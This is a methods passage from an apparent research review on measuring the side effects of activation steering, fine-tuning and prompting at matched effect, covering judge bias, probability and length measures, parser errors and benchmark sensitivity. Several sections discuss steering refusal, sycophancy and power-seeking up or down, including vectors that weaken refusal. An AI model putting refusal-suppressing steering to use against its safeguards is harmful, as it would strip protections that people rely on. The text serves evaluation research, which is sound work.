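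The reading can also be too high. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##" as an example of incoherent output. A sentiment classifier could easily label that positive because of the word "wonderful". If it labelled 90% of broken replies positive, the reading for the same model would be 0.85.

The table below uses made-up numbers to follow both errors through to the cost.

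| Coefficient | Rate in coherent replies | Broken replies | Reading if broken text scores 0 | Reading if 90% of broken text counts as positive | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 5% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 15% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 30% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

With a target level of 0.50, the coherent replies reach the target at a coefficient of 1.5, where the model loses 0.025 of accuracy. Under the judge that scores broken text as zero, the matched coefficient is about 1.9 and the loss is 0.038. Under the lenient classifier, the coefficient is about 1.3 and the loss is 0.020. With a target of 0.60, the method would appear unable to reach the target under the judge that scores broken text as zero, although the coherent replies reach it at a coefficient of 2.

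The first judge's scores also rise and then fall. Bas and Novak found that trait scores peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. The decline may reflect both a real loss of the trait and the judge's response to damaged text, and the trait score alone doesn't separate these effects.

These errors reverse when the aim is to reduce a behaviour. Gibberish contains no agreement with false claims, so a judge that gives it a zero for sycophancy counts it as a success. The measured effect is then too large, so the team stops at too low a coefficient and understates the capability loss.

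Dropping the broken replies avoids the double counting but creates a smaller problem, because the methods may then be averaged over different prompts. Bas and Novak treated a rating as missing if the judge refused or put less than 25% of its probability on numbers. If steering breaks the replies to hard prompts first, its average comes mostly from easy prompts, while the average for prompting comes from nearly all the prompts. It is safer to compare the methods on prompts where both produced a readable reply, and to report how many replies each method lost.

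### Coarse scales and ceilings

On a three-point scale, a reply that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge once in a fitting place and a reply about nothing but the bridge can both get the top score of 2. The average rating therefore barely rises near the top of the scale, even when the intervention gets much stronger. Suppose coefficients 3, 4 and 5 give average ratings of 1.88, 1.93 and 1.95 and reduce accuracy by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20. An error of 0.05 in the rating would move the matched coefficient from 3 to 4 and more than double the measured accuracy loss.

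The simplest fix is to pick a target level in the middle of the scale, where the curve is steep. Using the judge's probabilities, as Ong and colleagues do, makes the score finer, but the score still can't distinguish two replies that both clearly deserve the top rating.

Average ratings are also hard to compare because the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. For this reason, Ong and colleagues use their judge's ratings to rank replies but not to measure how far apart they are. Two methods that both average 2.5 may match under one spacing of the levels but not under another. Comparing the share of replies at each rating is an easy check. It also reveals the case from the previous section, in which one method works moderately every time and the other works fully half the time.

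### Length, style and halo

Judges may reward features unrelated to the behaviour, such as length. If fine-tuning on long examples makes replies longer and the judge favours long replies, fine-tuning will seem to reach the target earlier than it does, and its capability loss will be underestimated. Ong and colleagues tested how much length could explain their steering results. A statistical model in which steering changes length and length changes the score accounted for 11 to 19% of the variance in the side effects, depending on the model they steered. When they removed the part of each score that length predicts in unsteered text, the main pattern remained. This is reassuring for steering but only weak evidence about fine-tuning, which they didn't test.

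A judge may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own. This matters when a language model writes the training examples, because a fine-tuned model can learn the style of the examples along with the behaviour. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the examples and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which at least avoids using the same model for both.

A halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences the rating of one particular quality. If a judge rates behaviour and fluency in a single pass, a clumsy reply may lose points for behaviour as well. The ratings would then understate steering's effect on behaviour relative to prompting's, and the comparison would overstate how much capability steering loses. The evidence for halo effects in language-model judges is mixed. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judges tend to give similar scores on all criteria even when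 a reply is objectively weaker on some. The essay audit's two checks disagreed, so it leaves the question open. Separate ratings take little extra work, so it makes sense to use them despite the mixed evidence, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) makes rating one criterion at a time its main procedure for this reason.

### Too few prompts

If the true rate of the behaviour is 0.50, 20 prompts with one reply each give a 95% interval from about 0.28 to 0.72, which is too wide to locate a matched setting on most curves. With 200 prompts, the interval runs from 0.43 to 0.57. Bhandari and Wade used only about ten prompts per coefficient in their length experiment, and they say this is what limits its resolution.

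Sampling more replies to the same prompts helps less than adding prompts, particularly for interventions that are all-or-nothing on a given question. Every method should also get the same prompts, so that an unusually easy set doesn't favour one of them. (How the remaining noise enters the cost is a matter for the statistical test.)

### What the safeguards catch

The judge should see the user's request and the reply, but not the name of the method or its strength, so that this information can't bias its scores. When the intervention is a prompt, the steering instruction should also be hidden, because it reveals the intended behaviour. This blinding doesn't remove differences in the text itself, so a judge biased against clumsy writing will still score it lower.

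A separate coherence score catches broken text. Yang and colleagues instruct the judge to disregard grammar, logic and fluency when rating the target concept, since fluency has its own rating. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) also uses a fluency score to filter out degenerate replies. The coherence score must not depend on the behaviour. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses a coherence rubric with instructions to disregard profanity, sentiment and tone, so that steering a model towards rudeness doesn't count as damage.

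Researchers can then use the coherence score to decide which settings to compare. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) keeps only settings with an average coherence above 2.5 out of 5. Ong and colleagues do this step without a judge. They accept a range of coefficients only if the text's perplexity (how unpredictable it is to an unsteered copy of the model) is at most 20% higher than usual and at least 30% of the content is not repetition.

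A second judge, preferably from another developer, can reveal a preference peculiar to the first. Two of the three models that Ong and colleagues steered belong to the Gemma family, as does their judge, so they had a Qwen model score some of the replies again. The two judges ranked the replies very similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93 over 34,840 scores (1 would mean identical order). But the correlation can be high even if one judge favours one method. If a judge gave every fine-tuned reply an extra 0.2 points, for example, the order of all replies would hardly change. A more useful check is to find the matched settings again with the second judge and see whether the difference in capability loss remains. This check also can't detect errors that both judges share.

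Of the safeguards here, only human labels can catch a shared error, and how often judges agree with those labels depends a lot on the behaviour. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator on 248 of 250 replies about whether the model had refused, and the two disagreements were over whether a refusal was partial or full. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a study of fine-tuned models, two of the researchers graded 235 answers as correct or incorrect, and GPT-4o agreed with one on 90.2% of the answers and with the other on 86.0%.

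Agreement is much weaker for looser concepts. Yang and colleagues rely on an earlier check of the AxBench rubrics, in which five people rated 30 steered replies each. The correlation between the judge and the people was 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between the people themselves. The judge was therefore about as good as a typical rater, but the raters were not very reliable. In Ong and colleagues' study, one author rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation reached their threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent. The author was correcting ratings drafted by a language model, so the check was not fully independent.

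An overall agreement rate can hide exactly the error that matters. Suppose people label 250 replies, 50 of them from method B, and the judge is wrong on ten of B's replies and on none of the others. Agreement is 96%, yet the judge gets a fifth of B's replies wrong. The labelled sample should therefore contain enough replies from each method, taken near the matched setting. One can then estimate q₁ and q₀ for each method and solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

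θ = (p − (1 − q₀)) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

In the example with unequal sensitivity, correcting a reading of 0.60 gives 0.50 for A and 0.67 for B, so their behavioural effects are not equal. The correction needs a fairly large sample. With 40 true cases from B, an estimated sensitivity of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.88, which nearly reaches A's 0.90. Error rates can also vary within a method, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version of the correction that treats different kinds of output separately.

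Random directions, which Raj and Luo and colleagues used as controls, can also show whether a judge scores text higher simply because steering has disturbed it. If random steering raises the score, some of the real vector's apparent effect may come from the judge's reaction to altered text. Ong and colleagues found that random steering changed scores by only about 0.007 on their four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the normal coefficient, while the median side effect they counted as significant was 0.20 to 0.25. This is good evidence that disturbance alone doesn't raise their judge's scores, although the control covered just six combinations and one random seed.

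If steering with a random vector leaves the text fluent, it can't show how the judge scores incoherent text, so it helps to report coherence scores for both the random and the real vector. Yang and colleagues build their control vector from the same examples by the normal procedure, but shuffle the labels. A similar control for fine-tuning is to train on replies by the same writer, of the same length, that don't show the behaviour. Any rise in the judged score would then come from style or length.

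## Measuring the behaviour without a judge

Some behavioural scores come directly from the model's probabilities or from counting something in its output, so they don't need the rubrics, blinding and human checks that a judge requires. But such a score usually covers only a narrow part of the behaviour, so two methods that match on it may still differ in the text that users read.

### Answer probabilities on paired choices

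Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, works with questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The behaviour here is myopic reward, a preference for small immediate rewards, so the matching answer is the 10 dollars. The model reads the question up to the point where it would give its answer. Raj's judge-free score is the average, over all such questions, of the matching answer's probability π, which comes from the two answers' logits, z⁺ and z⁻:

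π = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻))

With logits of 2 and 1, π is 0.73. If steering raises the first logit to 3, π rises to 0.88, although the model picks the same answer both times. A count of answers would miss this change. The measure also takes little compute, because each question needs one pass through the model and no text generation. Braun notes that multiple-choice questions are easier to write symmetrically than free text, which is another reason researchers often prefer them.

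A preference for an answer letter can look like a change in behaviour. Braun cites an earlier study of CAA in which many inputs moved in the opposite direction from the one intended, partly because models favour particular answers, such as A over B or Yes over No. Suppose a vector only raises the probability of "A" from 0.5 to 0.7, and "A" is the matching answer in 60% of the questions. The average probability of the matching answer rises from 0.50 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the vector appears to have an effect of 0.04. Asking every question twice, with the letters swapped the second time, brings the average back to 0.50.

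Dividing by the total probability of the two answers can also hide damage. If the model gives the matching letter a probability of 0.45 and the other letter 0.15, π is 0.75. If strong steering reduces these to 0.003 and 0.001, π is still 0.75, even though the model would now almost always write something other than an answer. Reporting the total along with π would reveal this.

The two-option format may also favour fine-tuning. Training on two-option questions, as Panickssery and colleagues did, directly optimises what the test measures, so a fine-tuned model could reach the target level with little change in how it writes. A steering vector built from the same questions has less of this advantage, and a prompt has none.

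### From two options to free text

Raj tested whether settings chosen on two-option questions also work in open-ended replies. He applied the coefficients he had selected with a capability budget of 3 points to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, in all four models. Each prompt got three replies, one with negative steering, one with none and one with positive steering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated each reply from 0 to 4 for the behaviour without being told which model or condition had produced it.

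| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Negative steering reduced refusal, but positive steering didn't increase it. Hallucination, which here means inventing facts or accepting a false premise, rose under both positive and negative steering. This may be because any push of this size makes the model somewhat less accurate, whatever its direction.

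The settings had done much better on two-option questions. At the same budget, 48 of Raj's 55 nonzero settings across all seven behaviours had a lower confidence bound above zero for the behavioural gain on fresh questions. When he applied the hallucination vectors unchanged to 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common false beliefs, the score moved in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. The vectors carried over to new two-option questions much better than to free text, which suggests that part of their effect is tied to the format.

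The audit has some weaknesses. Raj did not check the judge against people, so the doubts about judged scores apply here too. The fall in refusal from 2.62 to 2.51 is small enough to be noise. He also removed 12 of the 288 sets of three replies because at least one reply in each was unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven under negative refusal steering and five under positive hallucination steering, so the results leave out some of the worst replies. Braun reports that Panickssery and colleagues did find effects in both formats.

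Even so, the audit is a serious warning for anyone who matches methods on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a team wants more refusals and adjusts a steering vector until it gives the refusing answer the same probability as a system prompt does. If the prompt also increases refusals in conversation but the vector doesn't, the team will compare the two methods' capability losses as if their effects were equal, when the vector has changed only the test answers.

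Sycophancy is a safer case, since the order of the three conditions holds in free text. But the judged score fell by 0.94 under negative steering and rose by 0.48 under positive steering, so the size of the change is less certain than its direction. The size also depends on the questions. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tested them on political ones, and vice versa. In the nine cases with a clear gain on the original subject, the median vector kept 46.5% of that gain on the other subject.

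Matching methods on answer probabilities also matches them on free text only if the same change in probability produces the same change in free text for every method. *Why Steering Works* (Xu et al.) reports results on Gemma 2 9B that suggest methods may differ in this. A vector trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers scored 99% on a classification task about psychopathy, where the unsteered model scored 50%. A vector made by averaging activation differences, as in CAA, scored only 53%. The order reversed on judged free text about power-seeking, where the trained vector scored 1.93 out of 4, barely above the unsteered model's 1.87, and the averaged one scored 2.95. The two tests target different behaviours, so the reversal may have nothing to do with format, but it's still a good reason to check free text for every method in a comparison.

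In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) measure the steering effect mainly through judged open-ended replies, because they consider these more realistic. They keep multiple choice as a sanity check.

### A shortcut for refusal

Probabilities can also measure some behaviours in free text without a full reply. Refusals tend to begin with a few typical words, and Li and Kasneci use the probabilities of those words to measure how far steering has changed a model's tendency to refuse. If R is the set of typical words, p(s) the probability of word s in the untouched model and q(s) its probability under steering, the measure at one position is

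D = Σ p(s) ln(p(s) / q(s)), summed over the words s in R

If the only relevant word is "I", and steering lowers its probability from 0.8 to 0.4, D is 0.8 × ln 2, or about 0.55. If steering raises it to 0.9, D is about −0.09. D is positive when refusal has become less likely and negative when it has become more likely. Li and Kasneci average D over the first four tokens of the untouched model's reply.

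The first few words of a reply can be misleading, however, because many helpful replies also begin with "I", and a reply can open with a refusal and then comply. In an example Raj picked for its contrast, someone asks how to avoid paying taxes. With negative refusal steering, Llama 3.1 first declined to give information and then listed several ways to reduce a tax bill. A measure based on the first four tokens would probably count this as a refusal.

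Li and Kasneci use the shortcut during optimisation, where its speed matters most. Their method removes from a steering vector the component that weakens the model's safety, which requires a score that an optimiser can compute and improve thousands of times. They then use language-model judges to evaluate the finished vector on complete replies.

### Preference and utility log-odds

The answer-probability measure can be extended from single letters to whole texts. Xu and colleagues take a prompt and two matched completions, A⁺, which shows the target behaviour, and A⁻, which shows its opposite. For a restaurant review, A⁺ might praise the food and the service, and A⁻ might criticise both. The model doesn't write anything. Instead, one feeds it each text and adds up the negative log-probabilities of its tokens:

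L(A) = −Σ ln P(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and the probability of the whole text is P(A) = exp(−L(A)).

Xu and colleagues split this probability into two factors. Preference is the model's inclination towards the target, and utility is its ability to produce a coherent and relevant reply of either kind. Let u be the utility and s the share of preference that goes to the positive side. Then

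P(A⁺) = u × s

P(A⁻) = u × (1 − s)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels u, and taking the logarithm gives the preference log-odds:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = ln(P(A⁺) / P(A⁻)) = L(A⁻) − L(A⁺)

Adding the two equations cancels s, so u = P(A⁺) + P(A⁻), and the utility log-odds are ln(u / (1 − u)).

An example with made-up probabilities shows how the two can move apart.

| | P(A⁺) | P(A⁻) | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
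|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.02 | 0.005 | 1.39 | −3.66 |
| After steering | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 3.00 | −5.47 |

The positive text is four times as probable as the negative one before steering and twenty times as probable afterwards, so preference has risen. But the positive text is now only a fifth as probable as it was, and the combined probability of the two texts has fallen from 0.025 to 0.0042. Comparing only the two texts would make the steering look successful, but the utility log-odds show that the model has moved away from both, possibly towards gibberish.

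Text length can distort both numbers. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a text of 10 tokens is 1,024 times as probable as one of 20, and the preference log-odds will favour the shorter text by 6.9 only because it is shorter. Xu and colleagues therefore allow the average loss per token as an alternative to the sum. This removes the shorter text's advantage, but exp(−L) is then a typical token probability rather than the probability of the text. If it exceeds 0.5 for both texts, u is greater than 1 and the utility log-odds are undefined. Fine-tuning on similar texts could easily raise token probabilities that far. It's safer to use pairs of equal length and keep the sums.

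### Are the two factors independent?

The derivation assumes that preference and utility are independent, so that u is the same for both texts. Xu and colleagues base this on earlier work, which assumes that different concepts correspond to perpendicular directions in the activations. A single pair of texts can't test for independence, because any two probabilities that add up to less than 1 yield values of u and s. To judge whether the independence assumption is plausible, we have to consider a case where the truth is known.

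Suppose half of the model's reviews are positive and half are negative. A⁺ makes up 4% of the positive reviews and A⁻ makes up 1% of the negative ones, perhaps because A⁻ has more unusual wording. P(A⁺) is then 0.02 and P(A⁻) is 0.005, as in the table. Now an intervention makes 90% of the reviews positive without making them any worse. P(A⁺) becomes 0.036 and P(A⁻) becomes 0.001, and the utility log-odds rise from −3.66 to −3.26. If the intervention had made 90% of the reviews negative instead, the utility log-odds would have fallen to −4.33. Utility appears to change in both cases, although the reviews are as good as before.

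The preference log-odds do better in this example. Their level is wrong, since they start at 1.39 when the true value is 0, but they rise by the correct amount, 2.20, when the share of positive reviews goes from 50% to 90%. A comparison at equal effect depends only on such changes, so it can use preference log-odds even if the pairs are uneven, as long as each positive text keeps the same share of the positive reviews and each negative text keeps the same share of the negative ones.

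That condition may fail when one compares steering with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on examples that resemble A⁺ raises the probability of that wording, so measured preference can rise more than the behaviour does, and measured utility more than the quality of the text. Steering might lead the model to praise the restaurant in different words, which would lower P(A⁺) and the measured utility even if the review was good. Using several differently worded texts on each side reduces this problem. A neutral text, such as a description of the restaurant's location, is also a useful check because its probability should depend less on preference.

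Xu and colleagues observed that slight steering in either direction can raise utility. They suggest that the untouched model's activations may not lie exactly where utility is highest. Uneven pairs may also explain some cases. The curves they fit to the two log-odds match the data closely for steering, LoRA and weight updates, with R² (the share of variation a curve explains) mostly above 0.95. This is good evidence that both log-odds change smoothly with strength, but little evidence about whether they are independent, since each is fitted separately.

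A fall in utility is best treated as a warning that the text may be breaking down. Utility, like a fluency rating, can't replace a capability test. Xu and colleagues themselves used a language-model judge to evaluate free text in their final comparison of methods.

### Counting tokens

Some target behaviours can be measured by counting, such as the number of tokens in a reply. Bhandari and Wade steered the length of the model's written reasoning with a vector built from pairs of wordy and terse answers to the same prompts. They measured the median number of tokens over all generations that ended properly. They counted a generation as a termination failure if it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens without ending, repeated the same sequence of words back to back, or was more than half repetition.

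The token count is exact, but it measures only length. Padding counts as much as an extra step of reasoning, so two methods with the same median could differ a lot in what the extra tokens contain. Token counts also aren't comparable between models with different tokenizers, though this doesn't affect a comparison of methods on a single model.

Leaving out failed generations biases the median length if they would otherwise have been the longest, although excluding them seems reasonable because a loop that runs to the limit isn't long reasoning. Suppose ten unsteered generations have lengths from 200 to 380 tokens in steps of 20, with a median of 290. Steering makes each of them 20% longer, which would raise the median to 348. But the four longest fall into loops and are left out. The remaining six run from 240 to 360 tokens and have a median of 300. The measured increase is 10 tokens, but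 it would have been 58 if every generation had ended.

The matched coefficient and the capability loss then come out too high, as they do with a judge that underrates one method. Fine-tuning that lengthened every reply by the same 20% without causing loops would be measured as adding the full 58 tokens. Counting each loop as 2,048 tokens would be a poor fix, because broken output would then raise the score. The median would be correct in this example, at 348 tokens, but it would jump to the limit as soon as most generations failed.

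The median can also be too high, because some generations ramble almost to the limit before ending and so stay in the sample. In single runs, Bhandari and Wade measured medians of 643 tokens for 8-bit Mistral at α = 5 and 725 for 4-bit Qwen at α = 60.

Bhandari and Wade report the failure rate as a main result alongside the median length of the successful generations, because no single number can describe both. Two models with the same median of 300 tokens are very different if one never fails and the other fails 40% of the time. With about ten prompts per coefficient, though, a single failure gives a rate of about 10%, so small differences in the rate mean little.

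### Longer is easier than shorter

Length steering had very uneven effects. Lengthening worked gradually at first. Qwen's median reply length rose 27%, from 203 to 258 tokens, as α went from 0 to 40. At higher coefficients, replies began to run towards the length limit, and eventually none ended properly. Shortening worked only a little before the models suddenly failed and returned empty replies.

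| Model | Most shortening before collapse | Coefficient at that point | Range with few or no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 30% | −6 | −6 to 8 |
| Mistral 7B | about 27% | −4 | −4 to 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 15% | −25 | −40 to 40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 12% | −160 | −200 to 200 |

For Llama and Mistral, the greatest shortening came about one step before failure on the grid of coefficients that Bhandari and Wade tested. Storing the weights at 8 or 4 bits had little effect on the shape of the curves or the point of collapse.

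These limits restrict which effect sizes one can compare. If the target is reasoning that is 10% shorter, one can probably match steering with fine-tuning or a prompt on all four models. No setting of this kind of steering makes reasoning 40% shorter on any of them, so a comparison at that target can only report that steering failed to reach it. The experiment used one type of vector at one layer per model, added only at the last token position, so a different design might shorten reasoning further.

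Failures also bias the median in the opposite direction here. Empty replies are the shortest possible, so leaving them out raises the median length and hides part of the collapse. If every generation fails, there is no median, and recording it as zero would make the collapse look like the strongest effect, which can also distort the choice of target level.

### Choosing a measure, and what to do when two disagree

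The choice of measure depends mainly on where the behaviour will matter. If the target is a countable property, such as length or the use of a required word, a count is better than a judge's opinion, as long as the failure rate is reported too. If the model will be used to choose between fixed options, answer probabilities measure nearly the right thing. Empathy and sycophancy in conversation exist only in free text, so a judge or people need to score them.

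For most comparisons of steering with fine-tuning, it makes sense to use both a judge-free measure and a judge. The judge-free measure can cover many coefficients at low cost and show roughly where each method reaches the target. The judge then needs to score only the replies near that point, which leaves more of the budget for extra prompts and human labels. Raj and Li & Kasneci both work in roughly this order, using a cheap measure for selection and a judge for the final check.

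When the two measures disagree, the pattern often suggests a cause:

| Pattern | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities rise, judged score doesn't | The method favours a letter, or its effect is tied to the format | Swap the letters and read some replies |
| Judged score rises, answer probabilities don't | The behaviour needs several sentences to appear, or the judge rewards a change in style | Compare with human labels |
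| Preference log-odds rise, judged score falls | The text is breaking down | Look at utility, coherence and failure rate |
| Median length matches, but the replies look very different | One method has more failures, or adds padding | Compare failure rates and read some replies |

If the disagreement remains after these checks, the two measures are probably capturing different effects, and averaging the results would be a mistake. Suppose a team matches steering and fine-tuning on answer probabilities and finds that steering lowers accuracy by 2 points and fine-tuning by 4. When it matches them on judged replies, steering lowers accuracy by 9 points and fine-tuning by 5. Steering is then the better choice for a model that picks between options, but fine-tuning is better for one that talks to users. If the team went by the average losses, 5.5 points for steering and 4.5 for fine-tuning, it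 would wrongly choose fine-tuning for the first use as well.

The team should therefore find the matched settings separately under each measure and report the capability loss from each method in both cases. If the same method reduces capability less under both measures, the choice of measure affects only the size of its advantage. If the order changes, the team has to name the measure whenever it says which method reduces capability less. As with the target level, it is better to choose the main measure before seeing the results.

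## Measuring the capability that is lost

Once two methods are set to the same behavioural effect, the next step is to measure how far each lowers the score on a capability test. The test can miss real damage if the intervention hardly affects the model during the test. It can also show damage that isn't there if the program that scores the answers misreads them.

### Why MMLU showed no loss

Bhandari and Wade originally planned to measure capability with MMLU, where each answer is a single letter and takes one pass through the model. But they add the steering vector only at the last token position, so they would add it just once per MMLU question. When the model writes a 200-token reply, they add it about 200 times, because each new token is the last one when the model processes it.

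MMLU accuracy stayed flat across all steering coefficients. This could have meant that steering did no harm at any strength, or that the probe could not detect the harm. A positive control added the vector at all token positions, which ought to lower the score if the probe works. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36, where random guessing would score 0.25. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of questions it knew fell from 73% to 15%.

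MMLU can therefore detect damage from steering, and the curve was flat because of where they had added the vector. They made GSM8K the main measure and kept MMLU as a secondary one, recording the switch as a dated departure from their preregistered plan. For each GSM8K problem, the model writes a solution of up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token.

Steering applies the vector at every step of a written solution, so small errors add up. Suppose a problem takes six steps and the untouched model gets each one right 98% of the time, so it solves 89% of such problems. If steering lowers the success rate per step by 3 points, to 95%, the model solves 74% of them, a drop of 15 points.

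Steering a single position isn't always harmless, though. Raj starts steering only where the model gives its answer, so MMLU questions, which are answered with one letter, should get very little steering in his experiments too. Yet MMLU was often the benchmark that most limited his choice of coefficient for Llama 3.1, so steering must have changed some of the answers. The effect of one steered position probably depends on the vector, the layer and the strength, so it needs testing each time.

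An insensitive test favours steering over fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses at every position, including while it reads the question, so any damage is likely to show up on MMLU. A team that used only MMLU could find a loss for fine-tuning and none for steering, even if both damaged written answers equally. The flat curve is still the right result for someone who only needs single-letter answers from the steered model.

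### How to run a positive control

Each method needs its own positive control before the main measurements. For steering, the experimenter first runs the probe through the steering code with a coefficient of zero. The score should match the unmodified model's, and a difference points to a bug. The experimenter then raises the coefficient until the model's free text is plainly broken and runs the probe again. If the score hardly changes, the probe can't measure the capability lost to this kind of steering. Changing one setting at a time, such as which token positions are steered, shows why.

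For fine-tuning, a model trained for far too many steps can serve the same purpose, as can a model whose final weight change has been multiplied by a large number. For prompting, an instruction to give wrong answers should lower the score.

This kind of control shows only that the probe can detect severe damage. Whether the probe can detect a 2-point loss depends mostly on how many questions it has.

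### How scoring can create a loss

Scoring GSM8K requires a parser, a program that finds the final answer in the model's written solution. Bhandari and Wade's first parser could not read some solutions that ended in a bare number and marked them wrong even when the number was correct.

Parsing errors matter most when an intervention changes how the model ends its solutions. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems both with and without steering. The parser misses 2% of the correct answers from the unsteered model, which usually writes "The answer is 42", and 10% of those from the steered model, which more often writes just "42". The measured scores are 78.4% and 72%, so steering appears to lower accuracy by 6.4 points when it doesn't lower it at all. If the parser missed 10% in both cases, both scores would be 72% and the measured difference would correctly be zero.

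Bhandari and Wade had stored the text of every solution, so they could rescore them all without rerunning the models. The corrected parser accepts a bare number at the end when the older rules find nothing. It changed the score of 1,644 answers in the 45 sentiment runs, all from wrong to right. If each run covered 200 problems at six coefficients, as their procedure implies, that is about 3% of the answers.

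The parser's error rate was 3%, but the errors weren't spread evenly. In one Llama run, the missed answers made steering appear to reduce capability by more than 10 points, the limit Bhandari and Wade had set for including a run in the pooled results. With the corrected parser, the run met the limit.

The researchers checked each of the 1,644 answers against the model's text and the correct solution, and approved every change. They also applied the new parser to all 45 runs. Correcting only the runs with surprising results would have tended to move the results towards what they expected.

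An audit of changed answers can't find correct answers that both parsers miss. To find those, one can read a random sample of each method's answers that are still marked wrong.

### Unfinished and unreadable answers

Some solutions have no final number because the model repeats itself, reaches the token limit or produces gibberish. Bhandari and Wade count these as wrong and separately report how often they occur.

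The rule for scoring unfinished answers can change the sign of the result. Suppose the original model finishes all 200 problems and gets 160 right, or 80%. The steered model never finishes 40 of them and gets 136 of the other 160 right. If unfinished answers count as wrong, it scores 68%, a loss of 12 points. If they are left out, it scores 85%, an apparent gain of 5 points. This can easily happen because long, difficult problems give the model more chances to fall into a loop, so leaving out unfinished answers tends to make the test easier.

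Counting failed generations as wrong makes sense for a capability probe because the user gets no answer. Bhandari and Wade leave them out when they measure reply length.

An answer cut off at 512 tokens might have been correct with more room. An intervention that makes solutions longer will therefore lose points even if the reasoning is as good as before. Raj took the open-ended replies that reached his first limit of about 2,000 tokens and reran them with a limit of 4,096, which helps to separate long answers from endless ones. A team should state its scoring rule and token limit before looking at the results, and report unfinished and unreadable answers for each method.

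### Different starting points

Mistral's GSM8K score without steering was low at 4 bits in both the length and the sentiment experiment, which left the model less accuracy to lose. In the length experiment, it scored 0.545 at 16 bits, 0.480 at 8 bits and 0.365 at 4 bits. The scores in the sentiment experiment were almost the same (0.544, 0.498 and 0.351), so the drop is very unlikely to be a fluke. Qwen and Llama varied by less than four points. Bhandari and Wade say the same of Gemma, but their figures for it run from 0.767 to 0.824, a range of 5.7 points.

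If steering makes one in ten of Mistral's correct answers wrong, accuracy falls by 5.5 points at 16 bits and 3.7 points at 4 bits. The drop is a third smaller at 4 bits because the 4-bit model answers fewer questions correctly before steering.

When Bhandari and Wade steered Mistral's sentiment, the loss in arithmetic was 8.0 points smaller at 4 bits than at 16 bits, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 13.5. They attribute this partly to the 4-bit model's lower starting score. But at 16 bits each model lost only 2 to 5 points on average, so a loss 8 points smaller means that steering made the 4-bit model slightly better at arithmetic. A lower starting score could explain a smaller loss, but not a gain. Noise may account for much of the rest, since the 4-bit model would have a small loss or none if the true difference were near the lower end of the interval.

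Dividing the drop in score by the untouched model's score gives the share of correct answers lost, which is 10% at both precisions in the example above. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, similarly divides each behavioural gain by the difference between the untouched model's score and a perfect one. Such ratios become unstable when the denominator is small, so they can't replace the drop in points.

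Steering and fine-tuning usually start from the same model, but people often fine-tune a 4-bit copy to save memory. If a team did this with Mistral and measured the loss from the 16-bit score, the measured loss would include an 18-point drop that existed before training. The untouched model should have the same precision as the changed one and be tested with the same questions, prompts, token limit and parser.

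### Losses outside the tested benchmarks

Raj chose his coefficients to limit the loss on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. When he set the limit at 3 points, 44 of his 55 nonzero settings stayed within it on fresh questions from the same benchmarks. He then tried the settings on two tests he had not used to choose them.

Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.63%, so the steered models predicted ordinary text somewhat less well. Unlike the three protected benchmarks, GSM8K requires the model to write a solution, which may explain much of the gap.

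The GSM8K loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions, because Raj used just 64 questions. Suppose steering turns 15% of the answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The loss is 10 points, but with 64 questions its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 21 points. Most conditions could therefore have a serious loss that isn't statistically clear. The average over all conditions is more reliable than the result for any single condition, but every condition uses the same 64 questions, so an unrepresentative set would affect them all.

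The perplexity test covers 32,768 tokens per model and can detect much smaller changes. The increase in perplexity had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the length of the steering vector relative to the residual stream, compared with 0.57 for the GSM8K loss. Perplexity is thus a good early warning, but it doesn't show which tasks will suffer.

Li and Kasneci used four capability tests, and the results depended heavily on the test. The table shows how many points the scores changed for two of their models, each steered with a vector for self-awareness.

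| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, α = 1 | Qwen2.5 14B, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −1.8 | +0.1 |
| GSM8K | −5.9 | −3.0 |
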